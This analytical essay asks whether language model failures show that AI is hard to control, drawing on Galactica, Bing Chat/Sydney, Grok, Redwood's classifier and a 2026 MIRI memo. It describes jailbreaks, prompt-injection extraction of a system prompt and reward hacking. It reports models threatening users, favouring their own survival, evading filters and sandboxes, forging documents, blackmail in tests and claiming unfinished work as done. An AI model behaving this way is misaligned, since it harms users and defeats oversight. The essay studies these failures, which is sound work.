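# Language model unreliability as evidence that AI systems are hard to control

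## How language models are trained and steered, and how they fail

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. As of 2026, developers also run them as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The models fail in ways that conventional software seldom does. They state falsehoods fluently, and they sometimes do what their developers trained them not to do.

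Two groups of researchers often cite these failures but disagree on what the failures imply for future systems. Deep-learning critics, including the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that current language models are the wrong basis for general intelligence. Many AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, conclude that developers lack control, meaning the ability to make a trained system behave as intended, including in untested situations. Control here excludes monitoring and containment, which developers can apply even to a system they cannot steer.

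### Pretraining

To train a language model, a developer first breaks a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This procedure minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Developers call this first stage pretraining. Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, was pretrained on a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

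Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in the style of its training text. Given the opening of a legal brief, it continues the brief and includes citations in the proper form, because briefs contain citations. The quantity −log *p* measures how closely the model matches the training text, so it favors truth and good conduct only to the extent that the text contains them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that imitating human writing gives models much of their usefulness but also exposes them to human cheating, bias and overconfidence.

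### Shaping behaviour after pretraining

A base model makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers therefore continue training it on narrower material, a stage they call post-training. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides current post-training methods mainly into these two families.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. The computation is much the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples as a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The examples don't have to be conversations. In experiments published in May 2026, Anthropic also trained a base model on fictional stories and on documents about who Claude is.

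In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model doesn't need example answers to copy, and what it learns depends on where the scores come from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come indirectly from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Next, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))), so an answer that scores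 two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score, usually minus a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

RLHF is attractive because it lets people convey a goal they could not write down as a formula. But the scores people give record their approval, and they approve of some wrong answers. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

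For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits this approach with removing a component that models could game. But models can also game the check. For example, a model can pass software tests by writing code that recognizes those particular tests. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for. Some tasks also have no answer that a program can check. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the field has moved on to tasks that an imperfect automatic grader scores against a rubric. The paper argues that post-training is robust to errors in these scores.

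A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. The model processes both together, and its parameters don't change. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its consumer product's system prompt than with no system prompt. Developers can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining takes far longer.

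### Why none of this writes a rule into the model

A programmer can make a cash machine refuse overdrafts by writing a condition that rejects any withdrawal larger than the balance. Another programmer can read that condition and work out what it does in every case. Developers cannot write such a condition into a language model. Training on examples and rewards shifts the probabilities of many possible responses at once, and a system prompt shifts them for one conversation. Nobody can yet examine the model's parameters to work out the resulting rule and confirm that it has no gaps. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

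OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and gives four reasons why models depart from it. Training may lag behind revisions to the Spec, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation that users bring. And a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. Better record-keeping would reduce the lag, but the last two problems are harder to fix because they arise in untested situations, which the definition of control includes. OpenAI does report that successive models follow the Spec more closely.

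Anthropic goes further and uses its own document in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write chiefly for the model itself. They prefer cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because training on a narrow rule may change the model's behavior in other situations. For example, they warn that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, might teach it a broader disposition to protect itself at the user's expense. Adding a line of code to an ordinary program does not change its general behavior in this way. Askell and colleagues still describe their training methods as imperfect and imprecise.

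Language model products contain conventional software around the model, such as access controls and filters that block certain outputs. These can stop a bad response from reaching anyone, but they don't change the model's tendencies.

### Hallucinations, jailbreaks and erratic behaviour

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In the best-known example, a passenger's lawyers in the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that relied on ChatGPT. The brief cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* as a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court, but no such decision exists.

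A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A user who is refused a dangerous recipe might ask for a scene in a novel where one character teaches the recipe to another. Askell and colleagues list role-play, hypothetical framings and persistent pressure among the ways people try to push Claude off its values. Such tricks can work because refusal training does not necessarily remove the underlying ability. Developers also keep versions of a model without the refusals. Anthropic, for example, tests a "helpful-only" version of Claude to find out what the model could do if it did not refuse.

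Erratic behaviour is a looser term for behaviour that the developer didn't intend and that neither an attacker nor a gap in the model's knowledge explains. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* reproduces a reply in which the model praised a user for "claiming not just connection to God but identity as God".

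OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It tended to favour agreeable answers and helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Within days the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm and then restored the earlier model. OpenAI could reverse the behaviour quickly once it knew about it, but its tests had given little warning.

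### Three kinds of failure

The word "unreliability" covers three kinds of failure, and the differences between them matter to the argument. In a capability failure, the system lacks the knowledge or skill to do the task. In a control failure, the system could have done what its developer trained or told it to do, but it did something else. In a specification failure, training rewarded the wrong thing and the system learned to do it. The sycophantic GPT-4o is a fairly clear specification failure, as is a robotic hand that Casper and colleagues describe. The hand's human judges saw only flat images, and it learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

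The invented ruling, *Varghese*, is harder to classify. Avianca had argued that the passenger sued after the two-year limit in an international convention on air travel. His lawyer wanted authority for the view that a bankruptcy had paused that limit, and *Varghese* provided it. Castel (2023), the judge who heard the case, described the fake decision's flaws in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. The decision named three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court, used another case's docket number, and quoted further decisions that did not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". When the court demanded copies of the cases, ChatGPT told the lawyers that they "indeed exist", according to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

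The episode can be read as a capability failure, in which ChatGPT lacked the relevant knowledge. The early 2023 version answered from its parameters, without looking anything up, and it may have had no way to tell a citation it had learned from one it was making up. It could easily reproduce the form of a judgment without knowing the facts of this narrow area of aviation law. The natural remedy would then be to give the model more knowledge or connect it to a legal database.

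The control reading differs on what the model should have done. If no court had ever issued a helpful ruling, more legal knowledge could not have produced one, and the model should have abstained by saying that it could not identify one. If the model was able to give that answer, something in its computation marked *Varghese* as doubtful, and OpenAI had trained it to be truthful, then it had what it needed to abstain but cited the case anyway.

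On the specification reading, training taught the model to give confident answers even when it had no basis for them. A person comparing two answers may well prefer a confident list of legal authorities to an admission of ignorance, particularly without time to look up each case. Casper and colleagues note that models can sound confident when they are wrong after RLHF, and that this confidence can draw more positive feedback. If the reward model learned that preference, OpenAI's training rewarded the language model for answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

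The court's findings don't settle which reading is correct, because Castel was judging the lawyers' conduct. More than one may be correct, since a model can lack a fact and also have learned to answer anyway. Later models offer better evidence. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. These cases look more like failures to abstain than simple ignorance. Researchers have more formal tests for distinguishing inability from unwillingness, and they disagree about how far the statistics of training make some false answers unavoidable.

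The type of failure affects what to expect from future systems. Capability failures should become rarer as models learn more. Control failures do not automatically become rarer in this way, and specification failures could get worse if more capable models get better at exploiting a flawed measure. A specification failure is also a control failure in the broad sense, because a developer cannot make a system pursue a goal without expressing it in a form that training can use.

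### From chatbots to agents

The public debate took its present shape after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At first the evidence was mostly text. By mid-2023, Casper and colleagues had listed models trained with RLHF that still leaked private information, invented facts, flattered users, expressed a wish not to be shut down, or could be jailbroken.

Some of those problems have lasted. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over AI-generated authorities. In July 2026, Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* reported that a court suspected AI had generated another lawyer's fake citations.

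In 2026, language models working as agents have also failed by attempting actions they shouldn't take. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, or fewer than 100 per million. In each case the model was trying to complete the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal.

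Some newer models also fail less often than their predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what developers or users intend) in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI still monitors all of the model's external tool use as a further safeguard in case training falls short.

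## Galactica, Bing Chat and Grok as exhibits

Three products from 2022 to 2025 are often cited in the debate over whether AI systems can be controlled. Meta's Galactica fabricated scientific papers, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users and declared its love to another, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". None of the companies wanted this behavior, and commentators disagree about why it happened. Some conclude that nobody can reliably steer such models, while others think these companies skipped work that would have prevented these failures.

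### Galactica

Meta's researchers built Galactica to help scientists who face more papers than they can read. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that would store scientific knowledge, find hidden connections between studies, and write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles. The researchers curated its 106 billion tokens of training text, which came mainly from 48 million scientific papers, with code and reference works making up most of the rest. Other developers mostly trained on uncurated web text. The researchers hoped that knowing exactly what went into a model would let them design it for a purpose, as engineers had once done with hand-built expert systems.

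Galactica's curated training data was an attempt to control the model, and the paper reports a test of how well this worked. The test, TruthfulQA, uses 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects to measure whether a model's answers are true. The largest version of Galactica chose the right answer 26% of the time, against 21% for OPT, a larger general-purpose model also from Meta. Taylor and colleagues called the absolute performance low and inferred that bad data could not be the only reason language models struggle on this test. They also considered it critical to develop a way to verify a model's output before it was used in production.

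The fabrications looked scholarly partly because the researchers had trained Galactica to predict citations. They put special markers around the citations in the training text so that it could learn which paper belonged at a given point, and it did this better than the search systems they compared it with. But unlike a search system, which can only return papers that exist, Galactica could produce a convincing title and author even where there was no suitable paper.

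Meta opened a public demo of Galactica in mid-November 2022. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, promoted it on Twitter. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022) quotes his promise that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

Users soon asked Galactica for papers that should not exist. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), a report for Wikipedia editors, describes a generated paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which recommended glass as a source of dietary silicon. An article about Soviet bears in space had fake citations. Sincere requests also produced errors. When the editors requested an article about their own online newsletter, Galactica generated a fluent one with the false claim that the newsletter had started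 in print. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried subjects he knew well and concluded that Galactica was dangerous because its errors looked real enough to slip into scientific submissions.

Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November, after three days. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts the outcry that preceded the removal. LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

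Gary Marcus, among the first to respond to Galactica, called its output "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math" in *A Few Words About Bullshit* and wrote that every other large language model he had seen also prevaricated. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Meta Took Down its 'Hallucinating' AI Model Galactica?* quotes him comparing such models to bulls in a china shop, "powerful but reckless". In his view, then, the fault lay in the type of system, and a more careful launch would not have removed it.

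LeCun defended Galactica by describing how people would use it. The Decoder's *Danger to science* reports his reply that real articles would contain new and interesting science, including those written with Galactica's help. Marcus writes in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun himself turned against language models when ChatGPT eclipsed Meta. Marcus is hardly neutral, since he also complains that LeCun has never credited him for making the same criticisms earlier.

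In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng supported the research but wanted a more thorough assessment before release. He traced the fabrication to the pretraining objective, which a model can satisfy while making up facts. He thought better accuracy would need a different objective or, more probably, a different architecture. On his account, a more thorough assessment would have given Meta time to find the problem but not a way to solve it.

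Willison (2023) reproduces an account of the release that Galactica's lead author gave a year later. According to this account, an overstretched team of eight released a base model "without checks" and relied on four disclaimers about hallucinations. They did so partly to learn what scientists would ask, so that they could use the questions in later training, including RLHF. Galactica fits the definition of a control failure poorly, because the disclaimers did not change the model's behavior and Meta had not yet trained it to abstain when it lacked a basis for an answer.

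Two weeks after Meta withdrew the Galactica demo, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had been through RLHF and still invented facts. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness at launch and said it was challenging to fix, and ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing services in history. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the gap between public expectation and the state of the research had been too big with Galactica. That gap seems to explain the outrage, but it doesn't explain the fabrication, which ChatGPT shared.

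### Bing Chat and Sydney

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that could search the web and answer questions in conversation. The new Bing ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT. The first leak came within three days, according to the timeline in Willison (2024), *Notes from Bing Chat*. Users extracted what appeared to be the chatbot's system prompt through prompt injection, which means slipping in text that the model treats as new instructions. The chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, became the popular name for the personality that users then encountered.

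Marvin von Hagen, an engineering student, had published those instructions. Tangermann, in *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, reports that when von Hagen asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, it called him a threat to its "security and privacy", wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his, and threatened to call the authorities if he hacked it again. Other users did much less to provoke it. One only asked where a film was showing, and the chatbot argued with the user, insisting that the year was still 2022.

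The best-known conversation, with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, should be partly discounted because Roose invited some of the chatbot's replies. Mowshowitz goes through the transcript in *AI #1*, a roundup from the time. Roose brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, and pressed the chatbot to describe what destructive acts would satisfy its own. It listed acts such as hacking and propaganda, which was a fair answer to the question. Roose later asked for a secret, and the chatbot wrote that it was in love with him. That request also invited something dramatic, but Roose did not invite what followed, when the chatbot repeatedly insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage and wanted Sydney instead. In another long conversation, an Associated Press reporter pressed it about its mistakes, and it compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to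 have evidence that the reporter was involved in a murder.

Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five messages each and users to fifty messages a day. It said that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, wrote that after many turns the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next line instead of replying. If the two had been arguing, the most likely continuation was more argument. The cap kept conversations short enough to avoid this in most cases, but it did not change the model.

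Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected eleven examples of Bing Chat's failures in a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field write. The post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023), expressed surprise at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned the model, since many of the failures looked new or worse than ChatGPT's. Hubinger did not claim to know the cause, but his "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat ran on a larger pretrained model, and that goal-directed failures like these are harder to remove from larger models. As partial support, he cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an earlier paper he had worked on. Mowshowitz pointed out that the paper measured how often models expressed a desire for things such as resources or self-preservation, which is very different from pursuing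 them.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, offered a more mundane explanation in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints. ChatGPT was then less than three months old, which Gwern thought was too little time for Microsoft to build its own RLHF system. Gwern also thought OpenAI was unlikely to share the data behind ChatGPT, and concluded that Microsoft had probably fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, on sample dialogues with little or no RLHF.

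A model trained only to imitate dialogues will match the tone of the conversation so far, so each hostile message makes the next one more likely. RLHF can teach it to return to a helpful tone after a bad turn. Gwern added that web search could make the problem worse, because the search tool could place new articles about Sydney in the model's input, where they served as further descriptions of how Sydney behaves.

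Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training, because inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time to reduce. Neither fact shows how much RLHF the February model had received, but both make it more likely that Microsoft left out a remedy OpenAI already knew how to apply, which would make Sydney weaker evidence for Hubinger's hypothesis.

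*What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered whether Sydney was an early sign of the AI dangers he had warned about. He answered both yes and no. He guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story from its training text and had not developed goals of its own. He also found Gwern's account plausible, thought the problem might be straightforward to fix, and saw no risk of a catastrophe from Bing Chat itself. He still answered yes in part because companies were racing to build ever larger systems with very little idea of what went on inside them, and nobody could clearly explain why this one behaved as it did. He expected the chatbot to become less strange and warned that the improvement might give false reassurance.

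Karnofsky's "yes" would apply equally to a charming chatbot whose makers could not explain its charm, so it does not depend on the threats, and a quick fix does not answer it. However, Gwern produced a good explanation within days, using only public information about how companies train models. An explanation based on the training method is less than Karnofsky wanted, because developers cannot use it to predict what the model will do in a new situation, but it can be enough for them to identify which step was missing.

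John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubted that most of Hubinger's examples showed misalignment. He argued that a model can output a sentence about harming someone without any internal computation that plans harm. He would have counted text that caused real harm or was optimized to cause it. Hubinger replied that he had chosen examples of the model behaving differently from how Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, and by that standard the threats clearly qualify. Wentworth's distinction also matters less once software turns a model's text into actions, as it does for agents, because a plan that began as role-play can then do damage.

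Wentworth also objected to the selection. If the list was meant to show Bing Chat doing what Microsoft did not want, he would have expected it to contain mostly invented sources, which he guessed were far more common than threats. He thought a false statement that someone relied on could harm Microsoft more than a rude one. Hubinger answered that ChatGPT invented sources too but was very hard to provoke into threats, so the hostility was new. That is a good reason to report it, but eleven striking screenshots cannot show how often ordinary users encountered the Sydney persona. Readers who knew the product only from such lists would have had a distorted idea of how it usually failed.

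Other critics blamed how Microsoft handled the launch. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed guardrails when OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT. Futurism's *Beta Busted* credits Marcus with pointing out that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India in late 2022, and that some testers had described similar misbehaviour on the company's help forum more than two months before the launch. One such post is dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Parakhin, however, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints of this type, so either Microsoft missed the reports or they did not reach him.

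### Grok

The developers of Galactica and Bing Chat had done little to prevent the behaviour that embarrassed them, but Grok's owner was trying to change its behaviour at the time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok as a chatbot and as an account on the social network X that replies publicly to users who tag it. Musk had promoted it as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots he considered politically biased to the left. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this false, complained that Grok was repeating the established media, and wrote that he was working on it.

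On 4 July Elon Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Its published system prompt soon included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok's account began posting antisemitic remarks. It made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler to deal with supposed hatred of white people, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in a 1992 video game.

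xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok's text replies on X for a time and removed the line about political incorrectness. It released its next model, Grok 4, the following day. On 12 July the company apologized and gave an explanation. A change to the software that feeds instructions to the model had brought back some old ones, which stayed live for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI reported that it had found the responsible lines through experiments in which it took instructions out, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. Musk's own summary was that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please.

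If xAI's account is right, Grok produced extremist replies because it followed an instruction to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. An employee with the same instructions would have understood that the company did not want praise of Hitler. Either nobody had written that exception down for Grok, or the new lines outweighed the text that covered it. Deep-learning critics can take this as further evidence that such models mimic text without understanding it. Safety researchers are concerned with the gap between instruction and intention, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, cites the episode in arguing that companies cannot control what they train.

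Musk soon gave a more complicated account. He wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt trying to avoid both a left-wing Grok and "MechaHitler", that this was surprisingly hard, and that too much bad material had entered the underlying model in training. This is harder to reconcile with the apology, because it partly blames the model that xAI had said was not at fault. Musk promised more selective training data for a later model, a remedy Galactica's makers had tried for a different problem, with modest results.

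In mid-July xAI acknowledged that when users asked Grok 4 its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the episode and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". Gwern had described the same loop for Sydney, in which publicity about a chatbot's bad behaviour becomes material for more of it.

xAI's own procedures had also failed before. In May 2025 Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, and promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, another change to the instructions reached the public and stayed up for most of a day.

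### Uncontrollable model or careless launch

A failure shows that a model is hard to control only if the developer made a serious attempt to prevent it. By that standard, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o is better evidence than Galactica, Bing Chat or Grok, because OpenAI had at least tried to discourage flattery. Carelessness does not rule out a deeper problem, however, because a developer that skips the known precautions doesn't learn whether they would have been enough.

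Meta's haste explains why it released Galactica to the public as a base model with no checks, but not why later products kept fabricating. ChatGPT had been through RLHF, the training Galactica lacked, when it produced the fake *Varghese* decision, so this standard remedy for invented references was at best partial.

Bing Chat comes closer to a controlled comparison. OpenAI released its own version of GPT-4 in March 2023, after more training. If large models resisted correction, as in Hubinger's scary hypothesis, that version should have been about as hostile as Microsoft's. It never became known for threatening people, which favours the view that Sydney's hostility came from a careless launch. People dispute how much the absence of later Sydneys should count in the wider argument. The comparison is also flawed because Microsoft's version had live web search and different instructions, either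 of which could have contributed to the hostility. A cleaner test would run the February model with search off, then with search on and full RLHF, but only Microsoft and OpenAI could have done this.

If Microsoft saw the complaints from the Indian tests and launched anyway, its judgment was at fault. If Parakhin was right that a year of use had raised no alarm, then ordinary testing missed behaviour that the public found in a week, which is more worrying. He noted that most conversations lasted only one to three turns, while the trouble appeared in long ones. Microsoft had apparently not tested long arguments with a search engine.

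How far Grok supports the claim that AI systems are hard to control depends largely on whether xAI could have predicted what its instructions would do. The company could publish its experiments so that outsiders could check whether removing three lines really restored normal behaviour across a wide range of posts. If it did, that would support xAI's claim about the cause, but finding a cause afterwards is easier than predicting an effect. In a stronger test, staff would write down, before a change goes live, how they expect it to alter the model's replies to hostile, political and ordinary posts, and then compare their forecasts with what the model does. Good forecasts would mean that the July 2025 incident was a lapse in review that a competent company could avoid. If even careful staff were often surprised, the system prompt would be a poor way to control the model.

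## The safety researchers' case: companies cannot control what they train

OpenAI prepared ChatGPT far more carefully than Meta had prepared Galactica, but users still got it to produce things OpenAI had trained it to refuse. In a December 2022 essay, soon after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander used this to argue that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their AIs. OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into racist remarks, so its testers probed the model for offensive answers, and RLHF penalized the ones they found. Users got around this training almost at once. For example, ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the request was written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Alexander pointed out that no person would fail like that, and said the people he had spoken to admitted they had no better method.

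Alexander did not think more RLHF would solve the problem. By his account, Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety laboratory, had needed about 6,000 corrected examples to halve the failure rate of a story-writing AI. If each further halving took another 6,000, the rate would keep falling but never reach zero. OpenAI also wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims conflict. With RLHF, penalizing unhelpful answers could encourage false ones, and penalizing false answers could encourage offensive ones. When ChatGPT lacked an answer, it invented one, which looked more helpful than admitting ignorance. Asked whether men are taller than women on average, it gave a false answer that seemed less likely to offend. Alexander thought a careful developer might still find a balance, as some people do.

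Alexander worried most about later systems. A system that understood how RLHF works could behave well during training and differently once nobody was checking, and its scores would look the same either way. He thought ChatGPT was far too limited to do this, so its failures are not examples of this behavior.

Alexander also conceded that OpenAI would probably solve its public-relations problem, because users were finding thousands of bad outputs for free and the company could train against them. He thought its models might soon be about as secure as ordinary computers, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break into while everyone else uses them as intended. He argued that this standard would stop being good enough once a single failure could be disastrous, or once a system behaved differently when unobserved. How well chatbots behave therefore doesn't settle whether he is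 right about future systems.

### What Redwood's experiment measured

Alexander's figure for Redwood needs correcting, because Redwood did not use RLHF or halve its ordinary failure rate. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continued fan-fiction stories and a separate classifier that estimated whether a character was injured in each continuation. The system discarded any continuation that scored above a strict threshold and tried again until one passed. Redwood trained only the classifier for safety and left the story-writing model unchanged.

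Without the filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. The first version of the classifier cut this to about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. Redwood then paid contractors to write injurious passages that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on about 6,400 of their attempts and twice as many automatic paraphrases. The retraining did not measurably change the 0.003% rate, but it made the classifier harder to attack. Alexander's earlier essay on the project, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, reports that the average time contractors needed to find a passage that beat the classifier rose from 13 minutes to 26.

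The filter was very reliable on ordinary stories, but a determined person could still beat it in half an hour. In one passage that got through, a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The injury came between a gentle opening and some gibberish about patrol vehicles, and the filter put the chance that the passage described an injury at 0.1%.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, regretted that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. He also gave a reason to doubt that much can be learned about alignment from the project. The classifier was a small model that often failed to realize that a passage implied an injury, which Ziegler called "a capability failure, not an intent alignment failure". In an example from Alexander's earlier essay, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs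 out, and the next sentence describes only the timer running out. A larger model would miss fewer such cases even if nobody had learned to control it better.

Ziegler proposed studying catastrophes that take skill, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings. A model able to do that would also be able to refrain, so the right incentives might be enough, and Ziegler counted this among the main reasons for optimism about alignment. Alexander had cited the same project as a reason for pessimism. The project supports the modest claim that training against known attacks leaves other attacks possible, but ChatGPT is better evidence for it, because ChatGPT could clearly recognize a request for hotwiring instructions when the request was in English.

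### MIRI's five points

Later safety researchers have had many more failures to cite. MIRI's 2026 memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* presents such failures as early signs that the technology is very hard to control. Some of its examples come from everyday use of released products, and others from tests in which researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour.

MIRI first argues that developers grow modern AIs rather than design them. It cites an everyday failure, Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, and infers that engineers can only patch local problems by trial and error. MIRI adds that Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and that xAI eventually instructed it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. MIRI is right that this instruction treated a symptom, but Grok is a poor test of what a careful developer can do.

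The memo's second point is that a friendly manner does not show that a model is friendly underneath. MIRI cites jailbreaks, which users devise on purpose, and conversations in which chatbots fed people's delusions. One mechanic started using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation. It later told him that he was "the spark bearer" who had brought it to life, and that he had access to blueprints for a teleporter. This case is more worrying than a jailbreak because he was not attacking or testing the model.

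MIRI also quotes an estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day have severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, and that 300,000 involve a severely vulnerable user. The second figure describes users rather than the model's conduct. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot caused psychosis, although MIRI introduces them under the heading "AI-caused psychosis".

Third, MIRI argues that AIs behave harmfully in pursuit of goals. All the evidence here comes from staged tests in which models blackmailed fictional executives. Such tests show that a model can behave this way under pressure, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

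The fourth point, that more capable AIs deceive and cheat more, has mixed support. OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret file from another computer. When a bug kept that computer from starting, the model searched its surroundings, broke into the program hosting the exercise, and used it to get the file. OpenAI had not planned this opportunity, which makes the case more natural than the blackmail tests. But o1 was pursuing the goal it had been given, by a method nobody had thought to forbid.

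MIRI cites Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, under the same point. Apollo found that Claude Opus 4 had tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. In a separate entry, MIRI attributes nearly the same list to Anthropic's report on an early version of the model. The two entries seem to describe the same tests, so a reader could easily count them twice.

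The everyday evidence for the fourth point is less dramatic but more useful for judging control. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, the laboratory's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the harder parts, reported that they had finished, and wrote summaries that made the work look thorough. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically answered at once that they had not. Because the models could recognize the omission, their failure to report it looks like a control failure. Greenblatt admits that his use of the models is unusually demanding, and that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem is misalignment and how much is lack of ability.

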